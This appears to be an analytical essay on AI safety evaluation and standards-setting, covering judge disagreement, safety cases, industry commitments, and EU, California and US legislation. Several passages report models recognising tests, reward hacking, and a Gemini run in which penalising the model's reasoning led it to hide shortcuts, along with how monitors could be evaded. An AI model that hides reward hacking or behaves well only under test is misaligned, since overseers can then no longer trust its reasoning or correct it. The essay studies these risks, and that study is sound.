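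*International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the better agent passed about 57% of tasks in its best language, and the other about 35%. The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on roughly 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages they were more lenient than the humans, the opposite of AILuminate's judges. If a browser test had that much disagreement over what counted as a pass, it would be useless for deciding which browser to fix.

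Another part of the exercise measured hacking skill. Faults in the test computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed. One model did worse when testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other hardly changed. The institutes chose only a few models and meant to study the methods more than rank the agents. Their findings about methods are still a problem for anyone who wants two laboratories to reach the same verdict.

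Korea and Singapore also tested agents on 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks. According to Singapore's AI safety institute, an agent could finish the work correctly and still mishandle private data, which a test that looked only at the finished work would have missed.

### Models that recognise a test

The calculation with 3,000 trials assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass 3 million trials, and the tester would still not know how it behaves in ordinary use.

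Models can often distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activity of six models. For each model, a simple classifier using that activity could pick out the test from a pair of prompts, one of each kind, more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Finding an internal difference doesn't show that the model acts on it. The classifier might be responding to something trivial, such as the multiple-choice layout that many tests share. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and examined separately whether a model detects a test, whether it is merely reacting to the format, and whether its safety behaviour changes. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they don't specify which of these was measured.

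Training may be making models more likely to notice that they are being tested. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that mentioned alignment tests more often as capability training went on, and often identified them correctly. In a simple artificial task, the model also came to favour hints about what would earn a reward over direct instructions. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning "metagaming" and found that it increased across alignment tests, capability tests and games. The company says that metagaming is harmless in itself but that a model would need it to get around monitoring.

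Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic, as recommended in the joint exercise, but tests with real tools could do harm. The institutes gave their agents simulated tools so that a failed test couldn't send real money to a stranger, though an agent may notice that the tools are fake.

### The penalty on Gemini's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers can read this reasoning for signs of cheating, such as a plan to edit a test so that a broken program passes. Developers call such cheating "reward hacking" because the model earns a reward in training without doing the task.

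Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe what happened at Google when a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. The model discussed shortcuts less openly, with hacking-related terms becoming 61% less frequent, but the features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

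Someone who tested the model only by reading its reasoning would have concluded that it was improving. If shortcuts increased by the same 26%, the number that the model did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

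A standard could easily create the same pressure on purpose. If certification required that a model's reasoning contain no mention of cheating, developers would have a reason to train against such mentions, and a model might learn to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. Internet Explorer's P3P filter had a similar effect on websites. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

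### From message formats to intentions

Some safety properties are nearly as easy to test as btoa, while others have no accepted test. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to test.

| Property | Example of a requirement | What a test can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Message format | A request to cancel a task includes the task's number | Whether the message is correct |
| Authentication | A server refuses an expired access token | Whether it refuses the tokens tried, though another way in may exist |
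| Logging | The software records every tool call | Whether the records appear, but not why the agent acted |
| Stop command | After a stop, the agent makes no more tool calls | Whether the software around the model cuts it off |
| Refusal rate | A chatbot refuses 99.9% of requests for help with weapons | An estimate for the prompts and judges used |
| Dangerous capability | A model cannot break into a well-defended network | A success shows that it can; a failure shows much less |
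| Intention | A model would not deceive its operators | Very little, if it can recognise the test |

The first four requirements mostly concern ordinary software around the model. A stop command can work by cutting off an agent's access to its tools, whatever the model outputs, and a tester can check this in any laboratory. These limits are useful even if nobody can measure the model's goals. For example, a $500 spending limit prevents an agent from wasting $5,000. They do less to prevent harm that an agent can cause within its permissions, such as sending a dishonest email when it is supposed to send email.

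It is easier to show that a model has a dangerous capability than to show that it lacks one. A single success proves that a model can break into a network, but a model that fails may have needed more attempts, better tools or a test computer without faults. The institutes acknowledged that the faults in their own exercise may have led them to underestimate the models' success rates. A developer that wants a reassuring result could test less thoroughly, and the White House's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

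Intentions are even harder to test, because a deceptive model may give the same answers as an honest one while it has nothing to gain from deception. A model's reasoning or internal activity can provide evidence of its intentions, but Google's accident shows how training can make the reasoning less informative without making the model behave better.

### Safety cases and incident reports

Engineers in other industries don't wait for a perfect test, and some people argue that AI developers needn't either. They say that standards can govern how a company works, that the company can present a reasoned argument for its system's safety, and that regulators can learn from accidents. Management-system certificates already cover how a company works. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for independent evaluators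 inside AI companies to examine training, oversight and serious incidents as well as the models.

This would reveal things that a benchmark cannot. An evaluator inside Google could ask how the mistaken penalty got into training and whether anyone had checked other runs. But evaluators still need a way to judge what they find. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and the field's independence. The letter addresses independence by ruling out, for example, payment that depends on an evaluator's findings, but it has no comparable remedy for the science.

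A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company that wants an agent to maintain its software might argue that the agent cannot reach customer records, that a monitor catches most attempts at sabotage, and that the agent does not know how to hide its plans from the monitor. Engineers can test the first claim directly. They can estimate what share of sabotage the monitor catches by planting examples. The third claim is much weaker, and the second depends on it, because an agent that hides its plans may not resemble the planted examples.

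A safety case at least makes this dependence visible, so critics know which claim to attack, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, but also predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The paper acknowledges that its measures are imperfect, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar trend in pre-release tests. A safety case that was sound for one model may therefore fail for its successor.

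Incident reports can reveal failures that are too rare to show up in laboratory tests. A failure that happens once in a million uses has only about a 0.3% chance of appearing in 3,000 trials, but it should appear around 100 times in 100 million uses. If people notice these failures and report them, the developer can find the cause. Relying on reports works well for mistakes that do limited harm, such as a wrong booking, but poorly for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first report might follow a disaster. Reports also miss harm that users never see, such as a leak of their data to a third party.

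### When experts agree on no test

Experts who can't agree that a test shows a model to be safe may still agree on how to run and report the test. The government institutes have moved in this direction. Their group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has changed its name to NAAIMES and refocused on the science of evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. A best-practice document from the network (NAAIMES, 2026) covers matters such as tracking results and debugging an evaluation.

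A consensus body could turn such guidance into a standard fairly easily. The standard might require testers to report the model's exact version, the number of attempts, the source of the prompts and how often the judges disagreed with people. A regulator could check that a report contained all of this, and a reader could tell a strong result from a weak one. A company could still follow the standard and release a dangerous model, because the standard would not define an acceptable result.

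That decision depends partly on who has the burden of proof. Google put it on eMudhra, and a regulator could put it on AI developers by blocking a model until they showed it was safe. But nobody knows how to show that a model's intentions are safe, so a strict version of this rule would block every advanced model, including useful ones. The opposite rule, which allows a model until someone proves it dangerous, lets developers benefit from weak tests.

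Rough consensus is poorly suited to choosing between these rules, because often no one can yet answer the objection that a test may not measure the right thing. A chair who declared consensus anyway would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to admit several evaluation organisations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ. Different results for btoa mean that one laboratory has made a mistake, but two evaluators may both have done their work properly and still disagree about whether a model would deceive its operators. Whoever decides on the model's release can still restrict what it is able to do despite that disagreement.

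## Proposals for consensus bodies to set AI safety norms

Even if nobody can prove that a model is safe, developers could agree on the precautions they will take before releasing one. Several researchers want standards bodies to write such norms, though few propose copying the IETF. Without waiting for a standards body, the largest companies have made safety commitments since 2024 at a summit, in their own policies and at the White House, and some have later loosened those commitments.

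### The case for a "second-best" system

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue for leaving AI rules mainly to private bodies that work by consensus. They don't claim that this would be ideal. An ideal system would be democratic, expert, fast and cheap to enforce, but these qualities conflict. Public consultation, for instance, makes rules more accountable but slower to write. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare private standards with government regulation as it works in practice, and conclude that private bodies allow more experiments, know more about the technology, adapt faster and work across borders more easily.

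Much of the evidence for these proposals comes from the history of networking. In the 1980s many governments backed OSI, a set of standards that ISO designed before the technology had settled. OSI was too complicated, and the IETF's protocols, which already worked, won instead. Many people expected Bluetooth to connect devices to local networks until Wi-Fi proved faster and longer-ranged. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, helped found the W3C after tiring of the IETF's "endless philosophical rat holes". The proposals present governments as less successful. The US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption system with built-in access for the police, but few people adopted it and a researcher found serious flaws. More recently, ChatGPT's success forced EU lawmakers to rework a draft AI Act designed for systems that each served a single purpose.

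Examples such as the internet's protocols and Wi-Fi give good reason to let people try a technology before a committee fixes its design. They are weaker evidence about safety, because anyone who adopted those technologies gained a connection. Mueller and Yoo accept that some AI standards, such as those against biased decisions, would cost companies money without an immediate return. The W3C has also produced specifications meant to protect users' privacy, including P3P and Do Not Track.

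They expect several pressures to make up for this. A company may adopt a demanding standard to avoid harsher regulation. Existing law applies when an AI system discriminates in hiring or a careless developer's system injures someone, and a company could cite its use of an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that falsely claims to follow a standard. If developers left a standards body to write weaker rules elsewhere, while academics and campaigners stayed and wrote stricter ones, the public might turn against any company that chose the weaker rules.

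The rest of the argument weakens the threat of regulation, which carries less weight if everyone believes that regulators can't keep up, though companies may fear clumsy regulation more than skilful regulation. The Federal Trade Commission had taken no action over deceptive P3P codes by 2010. Lawsuits work best when a victim can trace an injury to one system, which is easier with a faulty medical device than with a fraud that a chatbot helped to plan.

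Mueller and Yoo also doubt that governments can set a safety target and let companies decide how to meet it, because many AI risks are hard to measure. But a private body would have the same trouble measuring them.

### ISO, safety institutes and a blacklist

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) deals more directly with standards that cost their adopters money. It separates "network" standards, which companies follow because they gain by matching one another, from "enforced" standards, which limit harm to other people and need some outside pressure. In the example with two developers, the message format is a network standard and the safety measure is an enforced one.

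Enforced standards can spread widely. ISO 14001, a standard for managing a company's effects on the environment, had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, although certifying one facility could cost more than $100,000. Companies paid because a certificate improved their reputation, particularly with regulators. Cihon notes that the standard, which covers management processes as ISO/IEC 42001 does, has not solved the larger environmental problems.

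Cihon wants AI researchers to work through ISO and IEC because governments and large companies already have ways of spreading those bodies' standards. World Trade Organization rules push countries to base product regulations on international standards. Governments can write the standards into law or purchasing contracts, and multinational companies can require them of suppliers. Cihon found no similar legal mandates for standards from the IEEE, an engineers' association that also works on AI. The trade rules cover products and the processes for making them, so they would not apply to basic research inside a laboratory. Cihon thinks a safety standard for such research is unlikely to develop without a concerted effort by AI researchers.

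Mueller and Yoo are much less keen on ISO and IEC. They object that independent experts and campaigners can't join directly, and that ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs to read. Each side has a point, because an open body gives more people a say in the text, while ISO has better ways of getting companies to follow its standards.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) looked for lessons in other industries. Its report *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) covers workshops on banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. The green-building standard LEED fits Mueller and Yoo's argument well. A private nonprofit writes it and can update it quickly, and developers adopted it partly because efficient buildings save money.

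In other industries, a well-written standard was not enough. International rules let the most important banks choose the size of their financial buffer within a set range, and banks typically chose the smallest buffer allowed because it was the most profitable. An AI standard that let developers choose their own safety margin might have the same result. American rules for medical devices let a company skip new testing if its product closely resembles an approved one. After many small changes, each harmless by itself, a product may differ greatly from the one originally tested. AI developers also change their models often, and they understand the effects less well than device makers do.

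Narayanan and colleagues also want the G7 countries to discuss an AI equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. The task force publishes a "grey" list of countries under extra monitoring and a "black" list of high-risk ones. Of 98 countries it had listed, 72 had made enough reforms to be removed. The workshop report describes this as "naming and shaming", but members also apply extra checks to blacklisted countries and sometimes take countermeasures. An AI blacklist would need a similar consequence, such as customers refusing to buy from those listed.

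A further proposal, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), gives national AI safety institutes a leading role and divides the work among three groups of countries. Institutes from ten like-minded countries and the EU would handle matters that depend on shared values, such as how much danger from a model is unacceptable. The United States and China, perhaps with the others, would agree on basics such as incident response plans. ISO and IEC would keep the work that benefits from the widest participation, such as shared methods for interpreting what happens inside a model.

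According to the proposal, the small group would be quick and expert but would have little legitimacy elsewhere, while ISO and IEC have more legitimacy but are slower and less expert. The institutes' network has since concentrated on evaluation methods, leaving others to decide how much danger is acceptable.

| Proposal | Who would write the norms | Why companies would follow them |
|---|---|---|
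| Mueller and Yoo | Open private bodies that include industry, academics and campaigners | Market demand, fear of regulation, and courts |
| Cihon | ISO and IEC, through national delegations | Trade rules, purchasing, liability and insurance |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Private bodies and government agencies, with accredited certifiers | Purchasing, certification and public lists |
| *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* | Government institutes, working with ISO and IEC | Governments' endorsement and later regulation |

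### The promises made in Seoul

Developers' own commitments are a test of how far norms can go without a standards body. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, specifying which risks it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models from posing them. If no safeguard could do that, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

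By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had promised to publish a safety framework had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The 12 included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other eight included the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Twelve is a respectable number given that nobody could enforce the promise, and those 12 included most of the companies then building the most capable models.

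In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the quality of all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company gave a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or specified the capabilities that would make it pause development. The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company might act more or less carefully than its framework suggests.

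Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could score 52% by adopting the best practice on each point from across the 12 frameworks. This is a good argument for a consensus body, which could raise the best score from 35% to 52% by collecting what some developers already do, without waiting for new science. Scoring higher would require developers to accept limits that few or none of them have chosen.

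Several companies later strengthened their frameworks. In 2025 Google expanded its framework to cover the risks that a model might manipulate people on a large scale or resist being shut down. In May of that year Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's framework required those safeguards, though no law did, and the company accepted their cost.

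Other changes loosened commitments, in large part because of competition. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any such decision. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. The same revision added regular public reports on risk.

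Both companies reason like the two developers in the example. OpenAI's clause resembles the strategy of cooperating only while the other side does, but much of the work that rivals would need to see takes place in private.

The Frontier Model Forum could help set AI safety norms. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes guidance on good practice, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But it is an industry association whose discussions are closed to outsiders, unlike those of the IETF, and it does not certify that members follow its guidance.

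In late September 2026, after meeting President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes the accord as "nonbinding". On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed that the companies would hire external safety auditors by 31 December and set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

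The deadlines make it easier to check whether the companies have kept their word, since anyone can ask on 1 January who their auditors are. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge, because the auditors will start before the companies have finished the control standards. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor also has some reason to prefer a lenient one.

### What law adds in Europe and California

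The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives promises like those from Seoul some legal weight. It applies to the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations is one of these. A developer that signs must write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks it will accept, and report its assessment to the Commission's AI Office. It must also report serious incidents and, usually, bring in outside evaluators. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the underlying law.

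The European Commission appointed independent experts, not a consensus body, to draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The experts took comments from more than a thousand participants but did not need everyone's agreement. They finished in under a year, much faster than the committee writing the AI Act's harmonised standards. Developers may refuse to sign the Code if they comply with the Act in another way. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

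Under the Code, each developer sets its own levels of acceptable risk. Officials can question those levels but have no agreed standard to compare them with. A consensus body could supply one if its members could agree on it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies even more on what companies write for themselves. It requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If developers agreed on a practice through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, each would have to address it publicly, but SB 53 would not require them to adopt it.

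In that respect SB 53 resembles the California law that let a website comply by stating that it ignored Do Not Track. But SB 53 also makes it illegal for a developer to break its own framework or make materially misleading statements about following it. A developer may still weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The duty to publish a framework applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one maximum fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and a developer would probably worry more about the publicity.

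### Congress and the question of who evaluates

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating advanced models, none of them law, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They divide the work between government and private bodies differently:

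| Bill | Who evaluates models | What the government decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Whether to block a dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Whether to approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, whether to block a release, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

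The FRONTIER Act leaves the most room for a standards body, because someone would still have to work out what makes a good evaluation. The SAFE AI Act leaves the least room, and it would also apply to models that companies use only internally, which Cihon's trade rules could not cover.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in June, would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The original FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte sponsored in July, would have set uniform national rules to avoid what Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) calls "a patchwork of state regulations". Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support.

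If private organisations evaluate models, someone has to decide which organisations are good enough. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

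Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and a slow or expensive process for licensing evaluators could leave even fewer. A regulator would also have to decide what makes an evaluator competent while the science is still developing. But Narayanan and colleagues warn that without a body to accredit certifiers, companies may look for the most lenient certifier. TRUSTe, for example, certified many sites with faulty P3P policies. Accreditation could start with matters that are easy to check, such as whether the evaluator has other business with the developer and whether it publishes its methods.

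### Who could refuse an unsafe developer

Browser makers were able to make HTTPS unavoidable because nearly every website depended on their browsers. An AI safety standard not backed by law would need a company with similar leverage.

Insurers could make a safety standard a condition of cover. Cihon points out that following standards can already lower a company's premiums and help protect it in court. An insurer would care about any accident it had to pay for, even if the public never heard of it. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and nobody has such a record for a disaster involving an advanced model. They also limit what they pay, so if a policy covers losses up to $500 million, a $5 billion accident is no worse for the insurer than a $500 million one. Insurance therefore seems better suited to ordinary failures, such as an agent that places thousands of wrong orders.

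Large customers can demand certificates, but Roberts and Ziosi doubted that many individual customers had enough power over the developers of general-purpose models. Governments are bigger customers, and they could all write the same standard into their contracts. Cihon cites the US Defense Department, which uses several international standards when it buys software.

Cloud providers come closest to the position of browser makers, since they can cut off a developer's computing power. They can see roughly how much computing power a customer is using, but not whether the customer's model is dangerous. Several also have a conflict of interest. Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other developers and build their own models, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. A provider that cut off a rival for safety reasons would have trouble convincing anyone that safety was the only reason,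 and a provider that builds its own models is unlikely to cut itself off.

Governments can block a release even if the developer owns its data centres and does not need their business. The MONITOR Act would give the US government this role by law. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The arrangement requires the government to judge models well and to apply the rules even to companies it likes. A government that wants a powerful model for its own armed forces may also be reluctant to block it.

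### Objections and replies

Competition law worries many people who might otherwise support joint standards. If the largest developers agreed to hold back any model above a certain capability until it passed an expensive test, customers would wait longer, and a small company that could not afford the test might never enter the market. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that a large firm may shape a standard to raise its rivals' costs.

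Supporters can answer that courts have long accepted standards work when it is open and leaves each company free to decide what to adopt. A 2004 US law also limits the damages that standards bodies risk, though it does not protect participating companies. These points are a good defense of a shared test or a format for reporting incidents, but a much weaker defense of an agreement to delay products. Competitors who arranged such a delay themselves would face far more legal risk than a government that imposed it.

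Secrecy is another problem. The IETF works on public mailing lists, but engineers can't safely use one to discuss exactly how a model might help someone build a biological weapon, and companies guard their research. One solution is to publish the rule and keep the dangerous details private. A standard could require developers to test whether their models help with building weapons, while a government institute held the questions and answers. Cihon adds that a public commitment to a particular standard reveals something about a laboratory's practices without revealing what its models can do. Outsiders would still have to trust the people who ran the secret tests, which a public conformance test doesn't require.

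Critics also expect developers to dominate any body that writes rules for them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have called for standards to keep people "in control of the future", according to Hashim and colleagues. Altman and Brockman may well be sincere, but OpenAI would also have a large interest in how those standards are worded. Mueller and Yoo reply that well-funded companies influence regulators and legislators too, and that chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers often want different things. Such disagreements help keep developers from dominating, but the companies might all oppose a rule that would slow the sale of AI.

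Mueller and Yoo's better proposal is to change how a body defines consensus. If campaigners make up 15 of its 100 participants and all 15 object to a draft that the other 85 support, the body could still find consensus under ISO's definition, provided it had made a genuine effort to meet the objection. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group, so that the majority could not override the campaigners. They also favour money and technical help for groups that can't afford to take part. But if every group must agree, developers can block a strict rule as easily as campaigners can block a weak one, so the body will probably produce no standard when the two sides want opposite things.

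Consensus bodies are slow, but governments are often slower. A workplace safety rule can take the US government 10 to 12 years, according to speakers at the CSET workshops. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it. Mueller and Yoo warn that a hasty standard can give a false sense of safety. ISO typically revises its standards every five years, though a committee can start sooner. Slow revision would be less of a problem if consensus bodies left maintaining the tests to a faster organisation, as Roberts and Ziosi suggested.

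The hardest objection concerns developers who never take part. Unlike a website, which needs HTTP to reach anyone, a model works just as well without a safety standard. Mueller and Yoo themselves note that AI systems depend less on global uniformity than the internet does. The Seoul commitments attracted Chinese companies, yet by METR's count none had published a framework by the deadline. Talks between the United States and China might bring some of these developers in, and a blacklist could deprive others of foreign customers. Neither would do much about a model whose weights anyone can already download. A standard can reduce the danger from participants even if others ignore it, but participants will keep asking, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, why they should bear the burden.

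### Nottingham's "configuration layer"

Nottingham would address some of these problems by giving engineers less to decide. In *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy* (2025), he gives further reasons for governments not to choose a standard in advance. Once companies know that a text will bind them, they start competing over it instead of collaborating. Technical experts are also badly placed to settle conflicts between values, and often fail to reach consensus. Countries want different things from a global standard. A body that represents nobody in particular also has no right to make contentious decisions for the public.

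He admits that waiting to see whether a standard works requires a patient government and people who want to do the work. If the companies the law will affect don't take part, they can later claim they can't implement the resulting standard.

Even a successful standard leaves choices about how to use it. Nottingham suggests that a separate body make them. Elected officials would set the goal, engineers would design the technology, and the new body would decide which existing technology meets the goal and with what settings. He calls this a "configuration layer". It would be open to broad participation and preferably work by near-consensus, but officials might keep the power to overrule an objection. The European Commission has proposed a forum of this kind to work out which internet security standards European networks should deploy.

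A legislature could require that people be able to stop an AI agent and find out afterwards what it did. Engineers would write standards for stop commands and logs, but would not have to decide how much risk the public should accept. The new body would then decide how quickly an agent must stop, which actions it must record and how long the company must keep the records. Its rules would be stricter for an agent that runs a power station than for one that books restaurants.

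The division works because engineers know how to build and test stop commands and logs. If the legislature required that a model never deceive its operators, the new body would have no proven technology to choose from. It could demand evaluations, outside auditors and limits on what the model can access, but someone with public authority would still have to decide whether those were enough to allow the model's release.
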